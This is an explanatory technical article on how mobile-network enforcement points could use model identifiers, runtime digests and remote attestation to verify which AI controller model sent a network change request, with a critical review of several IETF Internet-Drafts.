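# Attesting AI network controllers with model identifiers and runtime digests

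## AI network controllers, enforcement points and remote attestation

An AI network controller is software that uses a trained model to propose or make changes to a live network. In a mobile network, these changes include shifting radio capacity from one customer to another, steering a phone to a less busy cell, or switching off part of an antenna to save energy. Another component, the enforcement point, allows or refuses each change. In remote attestation, one machine gives another signed, checkable evidence of what it is running. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would combine attestation with enforcement. The controller's request would include a name for its model and a digest (a short cryptographic fingerprint) of the model's software environment, and the enforcement point could use both to decide whether to apply the change.

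Das (2026), in *Execution-Finality for AI-Native 5G/6G and O-RAN*, works through a hypothetical example of such a request. A controller called ai-ran-controller-7 serves slice-17. A slice is a portion of a shared network that an operator sets aside for one customer or service, and the operator has a latency target to meet for the customer on slice-17. The controller's model, traffic-optimizer-v5, computes that the slice needs 12% more radio capacity for 120 seconds. Das's document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's protocol standards. Internet-Drafts are not standards and expire after six months.

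The 12% refers to physical resource blocks, the small units of frequency and time that a base station assigns to its users. Each cell has a limited number, so when it is busy, giving slice-17 extra blocks leaves fewer for other customers. A mistaken or malicious request can therefore do harm even though it is reversible and lasts two minutes.

### Controllers and their timescales

Software was optimising mobile networks automatically long before people talked about AI controllers, but the algorithms typically ran inside the base-station supplier's own software. As a result, operators could set performance targets but had limited control over how the equipment met them, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Five operators formed the O-RAN ALLIANCE in 2018 to open up the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects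 phones to the operator's core systems. The alliance specifies open interfaces between radio components and a platform, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), that can run control applications from other suppliers. The model, the machine that hosts it and the radio equipment it controls may therefore now come from three different companies.

The specifications define two RICs. The non-real-time RIC sits in the operator's management system and hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC sits closer to the radio equipment and hosts xApps. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the European standards body's edition of the alliance's specification, gives rApps control loops longer than 1 second and xApps loops of roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Loops inside the radio nodes can run below 10 milliseconds. The main example is the scheduler, which assigns resource blocks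 to users and runs in the base station's distributed unit. RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) puts the typical interval for rApps at minutes to hours.

Traffic steering shows how the tiers divide the work. An rApp uses performance trends across many cells to write a load-balancing policy, which the non-real-time RIC passes down over the A1 interface. An xApp applies that policy to current measurements, picks a new cell for a particular phone, and uses the E2 interface to ask the radio node to move the phone there. The scheduler then makes its own decisions slot by slot, without waiting for either app. Because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the scheduler has, researchers have proposed dApps, which would run inside the radio node. *dApps* (2025) describes uses for them on timescales under 10 milliseconds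 and under 1 millisecond. They remain a research proposal, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), current O-RAN specifications do not treat them as a normative control tier.

The slice-17 request would fit either of the two standardised tiers, and Das calls its sender only an AI-RAN controller. The timescale matters because checking a request takes time. A one-second check makes little difference to a change that lasts 120 seconds, but an xApp with a 10-millisecond loop doesn't have that much time to spare. *SoK* (2026) points out that the decision already shares that interval with collecting network state, communicating and executing the change.

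### Where a request takes effect

The enforcement point's location depends on what the request would change. For slice-17, the natural place is the distributed unit or the control logic directly in front of it, because the distributed unit's scheduler allocates the resource blocks. In the antenna example from Chih-Lin I and colleagues, an xApp requests a new configuration over E2 and the distributed unit applies it to the radio unit, the hardware that transmits. A request to reroute a subscriber's data would reach the user plane function, the core component that forwards traffic. An outside company's software would normally connect through a gateway that exposes the network's programming interfaces.

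Das lists all of these as candidates, but a gateway, firewall or policy engine counts as an enforcement point only if the change cannot technically complete without its approval. This rules out much ordinary security equipment, such as a monitor that logs a suspicious capacity request and raises an alarm while the scheduler goes ahead and applies it.

ETSI requires radio nodes to keep providing service when the near-real-time RIC fails, though the network may lose some optimisation. This suggests that refusing an xApp's request will usually reduce performance without interrupting service, which makes a strict policy easier to accept. An emergency-services slice short of capacity would be an exception. Accepting a request on weak grounds is harder to correct because its effects appear only later. *SoK* distinguishes the radio node's acknowledgement of a control message from any later change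 in the performance measurements, and adds that verifying the service requires checking the outcome. The enforcement point has to act before there is an outcome to check, so it can use only the request, the current state of the network, and any available information about the sender.

### What operators run and what they plan

rApps have reached live networks. AT&T (2025) announced that in July 2025 a third-party rApp had optimised its production network through Ericsson's automation platform, which the company called a first for any operator. Verizon and Ericsson report a field deployment of rApps that run around the clock in a closed loop, meaning that no person approves each change. One of them reshapes the coverage of large antenna arrays, and the companies credit it with gains of up to 8.9% in downlink throughput and up to 8% in uplink. These are the companies' own best-case figures.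 The national rollout of the platform was a plan for 2026, and several further rApps, including one that explains the root causes of faults, had still to go through testing.

Other announcements describe trials. Aira Technologies (2026) reports that an rApp written by generative AI ran in a test environment resembling AT&T's network in 2025, followed by a trade-show demonstration in 2026. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* reports that Vivo Brazil is testing an Ericsson service that turns staff's plain-language instructions into network operations. The article also quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who says that many vendors claim to offer rApps but few have shown successful production deployments. When Nokia and Ericsson (2026) agreed to offer rApps on each other's platforms, they described "Level 4" autonomy, the second-highest level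 on the industry's scale, as something operators are seeking.

xApps are further back. Chih-Lin I and colleagues place current RICs, with their rApps and xApps, in operator labs and research testbeds. The controllers that change live networks today are therefore mostly the slow ones, for which a careful check of each request is affordable. The hard timing cases lie ahead.

### What a credential leaves open

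Operators already authenticate the software that sends control requests. The controller holds a secret, usually a private key or an access token, and proves possession of it when it connects. Das grants that existing mobile-network security establishes that a sender is recognised and, in many cases, authorised to request a given class of operation. But any program that can use the secret passes the same check, so the check does not establish which program is running.

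If the supplier replaces traffic-optimizer-v5 with version 6, the service keeps its name, certificate and network address, and the next capacity request looks exactly like the last one. The same is true if an engineer rolls the service back to version 4, if a faulty disk corrupts the file of weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's output), or if an intruder on the server sends requests through the legitimate connection. Writing "traffic-optimizer-v5" in the request does not prove that version 5 produced it, because the software that sends the request also fills in the name. A model identifier can prove this only if it is tied to a measurement or a signature.

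When the model, host and radio node come from different suppliers, Chih-Lin I and colleagues write, the operator needs to verify the execution environment and identify which model version is in use after an update or a rollback. Software-as-a-service will make this harder, because the controller runs on a machine the operator does not own, with a model the supplier can change at any time. Analysys Mason's *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (2026), which draws on a January 2026 survey of 50 large operators, reports a high expectation that software-as-a-service will become the dominant way to sell rApps, because AI models need frequent updates.

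### Digests, signatures, nonces and trusted hardware

Attestation relies on several cryptographic tools, including hash functions, which take data of any length and return a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Das's example, returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or a model file of many gigabytes. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the input unpredictably flips about half the bits of the digest. Different inputs with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but a brute-force search for such a pair would take on the order of 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, and nobody has published one. In practice, equal digests therefore mean equal data. A mismatch shows that the data differ but not by how much, because one altered weight and an entirely different model both produce a digest that looks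 unrelated to the original.

Das also applies SHA-256 to the requested change, here the 12% and the 120 seconds. If someone changes 12 to 40 on the way to the radio node, the digest that the node recomputes will not match the one sent. An attacker who can alter the number could also replace the digest, and a digital signature protects against this. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with a digest of the message to produce a value that anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not when they were signed or whether the message is true.

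To check that a signature is recent, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable value that it uses only once, and the signer includes it in the signed message. Nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, so the signature must be newer than the nonce, and a recording of an old message fails the check. The assurance that evidence is recent and not a replay is called freshness. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, describes two limits of nonces. A nonce limits the age of the signature but not the age of the facts in the message, so a server may record values when it starts up and sign them much later. The server's state may also change immediately after it signs. The RFC describes two alternatives to nonces. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a trustworthy clock that many protected environments lack. The other is an epoch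 identifier, a value that a central distributor sends periodically to all parties and that they may reuse until the next one arrives.

A valid signature does not show that a message is true, because a compromised program can sign false statements about itself. Attestation therefore relies on measurement, in which a component other than the program computes a digest of the program's code, weights or configuration. This can be done in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The TEE can sign a report of its loaded contents with a key that the measured software should be unable to reach. Birkholz and colleagues place the protection TEEs offer above that of an ordinary operating system that keeps the measuring process apart from the measured one, and below that of specialised hardware that resists an attacker who opens up the chip.

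### The roles in RFC 9334

*RFC 9334* is an informational document that represents the consensus of the IETF community. It defines the roles in remote attestation and leaves message formats and protocols to other specifications. Its closest use case to slice-17 is the control of critical infrastructure, where equipment on a power grid or in a chemical plant would accept commands only from requesters whose attested state falls within policy. The table gives one plausible way to assign the RFC's roles in slice-17.

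| Role | Task | In the slice-17 example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces Evidence, a set of signed claims about itself | The server that runs the controller |
| Verifier | Appraises the Evidence and signs an Attestation Result | An appraisal service that the operator trusts |
| Relying Party | Acts on the Attestation Result | The enforcement point at the distributed unit |
| Endorser | Vouches for the Attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the server's processor |
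| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The supplier of traffic-optimizer-v5 |
| Verifier Owner | Sets the policy for appraising Evidence | The operator's security team |
| Relying Party Owner | Sets the policy for using Attestation Results | The operator's radio network team |

Inside the Attester, one environment measures another, and the measured environment must not be able to tamper with the one measuring it. On a real server, this usually happens in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. The kernel can then measure an application in the same way. Each step adds claims to the Evidence. If the chain stops at the kernel, the Evidence contains no information about traffic-optimizer-v5, even if its signatures are valid.

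The Verifier compares the reported measurements with reference values, the approved measurements for that system. It may require an exact match, or only that a value belong to a set or fall within a range. The Attestation Result can be a plain yes or no, or it can carry detailed claims that the Relying Party evaluates under its own policy. That policy is separate from the Verifier's, so the radio node may refuse a request even after a Verifier confirms that the server runs an unmodified traffic-optimizer-v5, perhaps because the operator allows that model to act only on other slices. Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of a system and trust as a choice that someone makes about it.

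They also warn against treating a clean measurement as authorisation. A company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Likewise, a genuine copy of traffic-optimizer-v5 could be running in another operator's data centre. The enforcement point therefore still needs the credential that identifies this particular controller, in addition to attestation.

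### The passport and background-check patterns

Evidence has to get from the controller's server to the Verifier, and the Attestation Result has to reach the enforcement point. *RFC 9334* describes two main routes.

In the passport pattern, the controller's server, acting as the Attester, sends its Evidence to the Verifier, which appraises it and returns a signed Attestation Result. The server stores this result and attaches it to its request for 12% more capacity. The radio node checks the Verifier's signature with a public key it already holds, applies its own policy, and grants or refuses the request. The server can use the same result for many requests and at many enforcement points, as a traveller shows one passport at several borders.

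In the background-check pattern, the server attaches its Evidence to the request. The radio node, acting as the Relying Party, forwards the Evidence unread to the Verifier, waits for the Attestation Result and then applies its policy. This is like an employer contacting an applicant's former employers instead of relying on a document the applicant brings.

The passport pattern is faster at the moment of the request because the radio node needs no outside help, but the Attestation Result may be out of date. If a result is valid for ten minutes and the supplier swaps the model one minute after the appraisal, the node could accept requests from the new model under the old model's result for the other nine minutes. The background-check pattern can reduce that gap to moments by using a new nonce for each request. However, it adds a round trip to the Verifier to every request, and an unreachable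 Verifier holds up every change, whereas under the passport pattern changes are held up only once stored results expire. Either pattern looks workable for a 120-second allocation. For an xApp with a 10-millisecond loop, a background check is probably out of the question unless the Verifier runs on the same machine as the enforcement point, which the architecture permits.

The routes also differ in what the parties must disclose and agree on. Evidence tends to be specific to one vendor's hardware and may expose details of the supplier's software. The background-check pattern can reveal Evidence to every enforcement point it passes through. Under the passport pattern, the enforcement points see only Attestation Results, so a common format for results matters more than one for Evidence. The IETF has standardised a signed format for attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT).

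Suppose the request for slice-17 arrives with the identifier traffic-optimizer-v5 and a runtime digest that matches the operator's reference value. Suppose also that every signature is valid and every nonce is fresh. The radio node must either raise the slice's share by 12% or leave it unchanged. What may an enforcement point conclude from the model identifier and runtime digest?

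## What a control request says about the AI that sent it

Both values would reach the enforcement point inside the request, which Das calls a Network Candidate Act. This is a network change that a controller has computed and described but that has not yet taken effect. The draft defines it as a JSON object, which is a set of named fields in plain text. It also gives a schema that software can use to check which fields are present and what type of value each one holds. Fourteen top-level fields are required, including the type of change, its purpose, its expiry time and the enforcement point that should apply it. Another required field, the initiator, describes the sender.

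| Field in the initiator | Compulsory? | What the schema accepts | Value in the slice-17 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| network_function_id | Yes | Any text | ai-ran-controller-7 |
| function_type | Yes | One of 11 listed types | AI_RAN_CONTROLLER |
| agent_id | No | Any text | ran-agent-7 |
| model_id | No | Any text | traffic-optimizer-v5 |
| runtime_attestation_digest | No | Any text | Absent |

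A request can therefore satisfy the schema without mentioning a model. One of the 11 permitted function types is "OTHER", so the sender doesn't have to declare itself an AI controller.

If a model name is present, it has no fixed format and no stated issuer. Das plans to ask IANA, which keeps the IETF's registries of protocol values, for shared lists of act types and error codes, but not of model names. Two suppliers could therefore each ship a "traffic-optimizer-v5". The name can still help an operator withdraw a model version, which Das gives as an example of a policy change that should stop earlier approvals from working. An operator that withdrew version 5 could refuse requests labelled with it. This would catch a controller that nobody had updated, but not one that ran version 5 and wrote "v6" in the field.

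### A digest without a definition

The schema requires the digest of the requested change to include a value and the name of the algorithm, which must be SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512. The runtime digest is only a text field with no algorithm name and no minimum length, so an empty string would pass. If 64 hexadecimal characters arrive, the enforcement point cannot determine whether they came from SHA-256 or from SHA3-256, a different function whose output has the same length. Two suppliers using different algorithms could therefore measure identical software correctly and still send values that never match.

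The format would be easy to repair. The IETF Internet-Draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) covers reference values for Arm's confidential-computing platform, which isolates protected workloads on Arm processors. Its entry for each software component must identify the signer and include at least one digest, made up of an algorithm name and a value of 32, 48 or 64 bytes. The component's name and version are optional. Das's initiator instead requires a name and makes the digest optional.

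The missing definition of the digest's input is harder to fix. Das does not specify whether the hash covers the operating system, the controller program, the model's weights, or a signed report about some of these. Version 01 of the draft, from August 2026, has the same five initiator fields as version 03, dated 8 September. Between these versions, Das added a passage on compact binary encodings that would preserve each field's meaning, but still did not explain what the digest field means.

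### "Attested" without a digest

In the draft's example, the request to give slice-17 more capacity, with the ID net-39f8820b, names traffic-optimizer-v5 but contains no runtime digest. Elsewhere in the draft, Das gives a sample decision with the same ID from a validator, a separate component that approves requests before the enforcement point acts on them. The decision lists twelve conditions as satisfied, including `"initiator_attested": true`. Nothing in the request could have supported that entry, and the decision does not identify any evidence, Verifier or appraisal time.

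There are innocent explanations. The validator may have obtained an Attestation Result in another way, since Das permits such results as an optional input. "Attested" may loosely mean "authenticated". Carelessness seems the most likely explanation, because the example omits four fields that the schema requires, even though Das labels it complete, and its 12-character ID is shorter than the schema's 16-character minimum.

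Fixing the example would still leave a larger gap, because the draft's sample procedure for the validator does not check attestation. It tests the nonce, the policy version, revocation, the scope of the change and several other matters. Das mentions attestation only afterwards, as one of several additional checks that an implementation may make. The suggested error codes include one for attestation failure, but no step in the sample procedures would return it. The enforcement point's sample response reports thirteen checks, none of which concerns attestation. An implementer could therefore follow these procedures and issue valid approvals without checking attestation. The enforcement point would not detect the omission, because the approval it receives contains the decision's ID but not the list of conditions that the validator tested.

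### Evidence, measured state or Attestation Result

The field's name is compatible with at least three inputs to the hash, and each would give the enforcement point different work to do.

**A hash of the Evidence.** Fresh Evidence contains a new nonce, so its digest changes with every report, even when the software has not changed. The enforcement point therefore cannot compare the digest with a list of approved values and can only use it to identify a particular report. It would have to obtain the Evidence from the controller's server or a shared store, check that its hash matches the digest, and send it to a Verifier for appraisal. This is the background-check pattern with an extra fetch, and it has the same drawbacks. The digest does give the operator an exact record of which report accompanied each change, which could help after a fault.

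A runtime digest could be **a hash of the measured state**, meaning the controller's code, weights or configuration. The hash stays the same until someone changes them, so the enforcement point can look it up almost instantly in a local list of reference values. That speed makes this reading attractive for an xApp with a 10-millisecond loop. It is also the reading under which a runtime digest can "match the operator's reference value". Both sides would have to agree on which components the digest covers and in what order, because hashing the same files in a different order gives a different result. The supplier would also have to deliver a new reference value before every update, or the radio node would refuse legitimate requests.

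The lookup shows only that the text in the request matches the text on the list. To establish that a machine produced this measurement, the enforcement point also needs signed Evidence or an Attestation Result containing the same value, and it must check the signature and age of whichever it receives.

**A hash of the Attestation Result.** Only this reading has a worked-out version, in a companion draft dated a day before version 03: Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for GPU, AI Accelerator, DPU, SmartNIC, and Confidential-Computing Infrastructure*, defines

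attestation_context_id = SHA-256(verifier_identifier || appraisal_result_bytes)

where the two bars mean that the bytes of the Verifier's name and the bytes of its judgement are joined end to end. An enforcement point that received only this value would have to fetch the Attestation Result, repeat the calculation, check the Verifier's signature and the expiry time, and apply its own policy.

The companion draft avoids the fetch. A validator appraises the attestation beforehand and puts the identifier in a short-lived signed permit, along with a digest of one operation, the sender's identity, a nonce, an expiry time and the name of the intended enforcement point. The enforcement point checks the permit's signature and contents without recomputing the attestation identifier. Das reports a median of about 140 microseconds to verify a permit in local tests, which used a payment request rather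 than a radio change. Appraising the attestation token took about the same time, so in this software the time saved would come from avoiding the fetch, not from faster computation.

The companion draft is the best clue to what Das intends, but it is inconclusive. Its identifier has a different name, and the validator writes and signs it. In the mobile-network draft, the controller's side fills in the request, including the runtime digest. The word "runtime" also fits measured state better than it fits a Verifier's judgement.

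If implementers guess differently, a controller may send a hash of its Evidence to a radio node that expects a measurement, and the node will refuse every request. An engineer under pressure to restore service might then relax the rule so that any non-empty value passes. That would be worse than having no field, because operators would believe the node was verifying the value.

### Copying the digest

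The enforcement point can recompute the digest of the requested change from the request. The companion draft requires the gateway to do this by rebuilding the operation from the request it received, "rather than trusting a digest supplied by the workload". The radio node cannot recompute the runtime digest, because it does not have the controller's memory, program files or weights and cannot reconstruct them from the request. Without further evidence, the runtime digest is, like the model name, only a claim by the sender.

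Anyone who has seen the digest can repeat it. The controller sends it to the validator and the enforcement point, and either may write it to a log. If it is a hash of measured state, every operator running the same build of traffic-optimizer-v5 has the same value, and the supplier must distribute that value as a reference for the scheme to work. An impostor needs only the digest's 64 characters, so it doesn't matter that SHA-256 makes it impractical to recover the software from them.

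An intruder on the server of ai-ran-controller-7 could replace the model with an altered one and leave the code that builds requests unchanged. If that code reads the digest from a configuration file, the next request will still contain the approved value, and the radio node will find a match. The same thing happens if an engineer rolls back to version 4 and forgets to edit the file. If a request contains a copied hash of Evidence or of an Attestation Result, the hash leads the enforcement point to a genuine document about another machine or an earlier time.

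Hashing the whole request detects later changes to the model name, but it cannot show that the name was correct to begin with. In Das's design, the validator's signed approval includes a digest of the request, and the enforcement point recomputes that digest before applying the change. If someone changes the model name from v5 to v4 after approval, the digests differ and the enforcement point refuses the request. If the controller wrote the wrong name in the original request, the digests still match because both cover the same wrong name.

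Even the protection against alteration depends on details left to implementers. JSON allows the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, and either difference changes the hash, so both sides must agree on one way to write the request as bytes. Das also recommends hashing a request's "load-bearing" attributes. The draft's conceptual list of what a request describes includes agent and tool identifiers but omits the model and its runtime digest. The sample code for the enforcement point hashes the entire request, which covers both fields, but an implementation that hashed only the listed attributes would let someone change either one unnoticed.

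### What would make the fields checkable

The runtime digest needs a signature from a party other than the software it describes. That signature could be the trusted hardware's on the Evidence or the Verifier's on the Attestation Result.

The attestation also needs its own proof of freshness. The request already has a required nonce, which lets the enforcement point detect a repeated request. But that nonce doesn't establish the attestation's age unless the signed Evidence also contains it or another nonce chosen by the checking party. The schema does not specify who generates the request nonce. If the controller does, it could attach last month's Evidence to a request with a new nonce.

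Fresh, signed Evidence can still describe the wrong machine, so the attestation has to identify a key that only the measured environment can use. The controller then proves possession of that key when it sends the request. An August draft from the IETF (2026) takes this approach for TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections. It describes an extension that binds the key authenticating a connection to a remote attestation session. This may not be enough for an xApp, because its request reaches the radio node over the RIC's E2 connection. A key bound to that connection would identify the RIC but not which of its xApps sent the request. The xApp would probably have to sign each request with its own attested key.

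Finally, someone has to supply a reference value, along with its algorithm, a precise description of what it covers, and a signature from a party the operator trusts. Otherwise the Verifier can determine exactly what is running but cannot check whether it is traffic-optimizer-v5.

For slice-17, the pieces could fit together as follows:

1. The Verifier sends a nonce to the controller's server.
2. The server's trusted hardware signs Evidence that contains the nonce, the measurements and a public key whose private half stays inside the measured environment.
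3. The Verifier compares the measurements with the supplier's reference value for traffic-optimizer-v5 and signs an Attestation Result that names the model, the public key and an expiry time.
4. The controller signs its request for 12% more capacity with the private key and attaches the Attestation Result.
5. The radio node checks both signatures, the expiry time and the request's own nonce, then applies its policy.

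The model name the radio node relies on now comes from the Attestation Result, and ultimately from whoever signed the reference value. The node can ignore the name the controller wrote in the request, or refuse the change if the two names differ.

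## The case for admitting controllers by measured identity

If a Verifier checks the model, an operator can have the enforcement point refuse any controller that cannot prove it runs an approved model on an approved platform. A valid certificate would no longer be enough for ai-ran-controller-7. Its server would also have to supply fresh, signed Evidence that it has loaded traffic-optimizer-v5 inside hardware the operator accepts.

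Before a model moves capacity on a live network, the operator's engineers test it in a lab or on a few cells. Their results apply to the build they tested. They have no results for a later build or a corrupted copy. A matching measurement links the copy running in the network to the one they tested. Those tests may be the best information available when a request arrives, but they are useful only if the operator can establish which model sent it.

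If an xApp is wrongly refused, the operator usually loses only some optimisation until somebody corrects the approved list. The list also makes withdrawal quick. If engineers find a fault in version 5, they delete its measurement from the list, and enforcement points refuse every copy, including those on forgotten servers, once any stored Attestation Results expire.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) states this view most clearly. A profile is a set of rules for using a general standard in one field, and this one adds 13 claims about AI models to the IETF's attestation token. It is an individual Internet-Draft written at Huawei, and no IETF working group had adopted it. Version 01 expired on 27 August 2026, apparently without a successor.

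### From the processor to the model

Messous and colleagues describe a chain of measurements that begins in hardware. The processor's root of trust, which every later check depends on, measures the TEE or secure operating system. The TEE then measures the AI agent's model files and policy settings. An agent here is the whole controller program, including the code around the model. The profile defines agents as systems built on large language models, but its sample token describes a model called slice-opt-cnn, whose name suggests a much smaller neural network. The token's claims would therefore also fit an ordinary capacity optimiser.

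In this design, a component beneath the agent supplies the model's digest. An altered agent can't report an approved digest copied from a configuration file, because the agent doesn't fill in that part of the Evidence.

The profile does not specify how the measurements accumulate. Trusted hardware commonly uses a register, a small store inside the chip that software can extend but cannot overwrite. A restart sets the register to a fixed value, often all zeros, and each measurement then enters by one rule:

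new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the bars again join two values. In a simplified version of the slice-17 server, with m standing for the digest of each component, the register would pass through four values:

```
r1 = H(0  || m_firmware)
r2 = H(r1 || m_TEE)
r3 = H(r2 || m_agent)
r4 = H(r3 || m_model)
```

If an intruder replaces the model, the last step produces a wrong value instead of the approved value, r4. The intruder cannot write r4 back to the register and can only extend it again. To get r4 that way, they would need an input x for which H(wrong value || x) = r4, and finding one would take about 2<sup>256</sup> guesses.

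The rule does not stop a component from entering a false measurement. If the agent that measures the model has been altered, it could enter the digest of version 5 and then load something else. But the TEE measured the agent before it ran, so the alteration already shows in r3. Each measurement is only as reliable as the component that made it, and the chain of components starts with the hardware, whose weaknesses are a separate problem.

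A Verifier that receives only r4 can tell that something changed but not what. The server therefore also sends a log of the individual measurements. The Verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that it produces the value the hardware signed. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* that such a running hash exposes an Attester that does not report the exact set of measurements it took.

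The log also keeps the approved list manageable. Suppose the operator accepts four firmware versions, three TEE images, five agent builds and six models. A Verifier that compares only the final register needs 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 reference values, while one that reads the log needs 4 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 18. Updates without a restart make the difference larger, because a server that moved from model version 5 to version 6 has a different register value from one that started with version 6, even though both logs show version 6 as the latest model. This is a strong argument against a single runtime digest like the one in Das's request.

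The profile is less clear about what measures the model. In its main diagram, the TEE does, but in the accompanying text, the TEE's launch digest covers the agent's code and configuration, and the agent's runtime checks each model supplier's signature before loading the model. A launch digest records what the protected environment contained when it started, so it would not cover a weights file that the agent opened later. In that case, a Verifier should rely on the model hash only after it has matched the agent's own code.

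The signatures have a similar gap. The AI operator signs the agent's part of the token with a key that the platform's owner endorses, but Messous and colleagues do not require the private key to stay inside the measured environment. If the operator keeps the key on an office server, the signature shows that the operator approved a description of the agent, but not that the agent is running.

### What the Verifier can measure

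The profile's 13 claims sit side by side in the token, but a Verifier can test only some of them against the running software.

| Claim | Content | Basis for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-hash | Digest of the saved weights and architecture | Measurement |
| model-arch-digest | Digest of the model's computational graph | Measurement |
| input-policy-digest | Digest of the rules on permitted inputs | Measurement of the document, not of compliance |
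| ai-sbom-ref | Link to, digest of or extract from a list of software components | Inspection of the list |
| ai-model-id | Name of the model | Signed link between name and hash |
| training-data-id, training-geo-region | Name of the training dataset and the countries it came from | Word of the signer |
| dp-epsilon | Privacy parameter used in training | Word of the signer |
| data-retention-policy | How long the agent keeps data | Word of the signer |
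| owner-id | Person or organisation responsible | Signed identity record |
| capabilities, allowed-apis, allowed-slice-types | What the agent can or may do | Grant from a party with that authority |

The model identifier is a URN, a structured name intended to be globally unique. Model owners should use their own namespace, based for example on a domain name, so that two suppliers don't both use the bare name "traffic-optimizer-v5". Messous and colleagues also ask Verifiers to accept names only from trusted namespaces. But anybody can type another company's namespace, so the Verifier still needs a signed statement that ties the name to a hash.

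The model hash covers both weights and architecture. The architecture digest covers only the computational graph, meaning the model's operations and the connections between them. If the supplier retrains version 5 on newer traffic, the model hash changes but the architecture digest can stay the same. An operator could use this to treat a retrained model differently from a redesigned one, for example by giving it a shorter test. Admitting a model on the architecture digest alone would be unwise, since the weights determine what the graph computes.

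Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the saved model file, not the values in memory. The same weights therefore produce different digests when saved in different formats, such as ONNX and PyTorch. The profile calls for a "canonical serialization" but doesn't define one, so the supplier must state which file it hashed.

The input policy might restrict ai-ran-controller-7 to measurements from certain regions or slice types. A matching digest shows which policy document the TEE measured, but the controller could still ignore that policy unless the measured software includes the code that enforces it. Similarly, a software component list can have a correct digest but omit a library.

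No inspection of the finished model can establish the privacy parameter, epsilon. Differential privacy limits how much one person's records can affect the result of training. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The profile's sample token gives ε = 0.5, which means that including one person's records can make any outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely. This bound applies to all the models the training procedure might have produced, but the Verifier has only one model file. A procedure that meets the bound and one that doesn't could, in principle, produce identical weights. Many training methods also need a second parameter, delta, which the profile omits.

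Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a signed record of training data that would make such claims easier to audit. The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each node is the hash of the nodes below it. The top hash commits the developer to the whole collection, and a short proof can later show that a particular document was in it. The developer signs the top hash and refers to that record in the signature on the weights.

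This would catch a developer who later changed the account of what was in the dataset. It would not show that training used those documents, or only those, because nobody repeats the training run. Some fields in Sharif's record, such as one declaring all the data licensed, are signed statements rather than measurements. The signature gives an operator someone to hold responsible if they prove false, which is useful in a contract dispute.

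Messous and colleagues contrast their "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims" with the abstract capabilities in an earlier draft. That description fits the model hash but not epsilon or the profile's capabilities claim, whose example value is "slice-optimization". A well-designed policy would treat the two kinds of claim separately, and the enforcement point would refuse a controller with the wrong hash regardless of what the token states about its training.

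### Errors in the hash codes

Each digest claim contains the hash and a code for its algorithm, which fixes one fault in Das's unlabelled text field. Two of the codes are wrong. Messous and colleagues give −16 for SHA-256, −44 for SHA-384 and −45 for SHA3-256, and refer implementers to the official registry. IANA's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (2017) also lists −16 for SHA-256, but it assigns −43 to SHA-384, −44 to SHA-512 and −45 to SHAKE256, a function related to SHA3-256 but with a 512-bit output.

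The sample token labels its model and policy digests −44, and each is 30 bytes long. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, SHA-384 48 and SHA-512 64, so the values are probably placeholders. Several of the draft's other examples omit the "urn" at the start of the model name. These errors are easy to correct, but they matter to implementers. A supplier that followed the draft would hash its model with SHA-384 and label the result −44, but a Verifier that followed IANA's registry would interpret −44 as SHA-512 and reject a legitimate controller.

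Even with correct codes, other parts of the system would have to provide most of the protection. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, the RFC that defines these hash codes, Schaad warns that content accompanied only by a digest and an algorithm identifier has no strong protection. Messous and colleagues address this in their security section with seven recommendations, including binding claims to trusted hardware where it is available, checking model hashes against an authoritative catalogue, and using a nonce or an expiry time to prevent replay. They phrase these as "should" or weaker, so an implementation with no hardware root could still conform. The strict rule needs to make hardware binding compulsory.

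### Controllers with several models

Suppose ai-ran-controller-7 uses a language model to interpret the operator's goals and traffic-optimizer-v5 to calculate the number of resource blocks. A single model hash would cover only one of them. The profile therefore uses submodules, which are sets of claims nested inside a larger token. Each model would have its own entry, with a name and hash, inside the agent's entry. The agent's entry would sit inside the TEE's entry, which would sit inside the platform's.

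Nested entries can themselves be signed tokens, each signed with its owner's key. A lead Verifier checks the platform's signature against a trusted key for that hardware. It then passes the TEE's entry to a Verifier that has the information needed to check that TEE, and the agent's entry to one configured with the AI operator's keys. It may also send the model entries to a service that maintains a catalogue of approved models.

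If any entry fails, the lead Verifier must reject the whole attestation unless the operator's policy explicitly allows partial trust. Messous and colleagues give a non-critical auxiliary model as a possible exception. Neither model in the slice-17 controller looks safe to exempt, since a misinterpreted goal could lead the optimiser to solve the wrong problem even if the optimiser itself works correctly.

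### Telecom claims and standards

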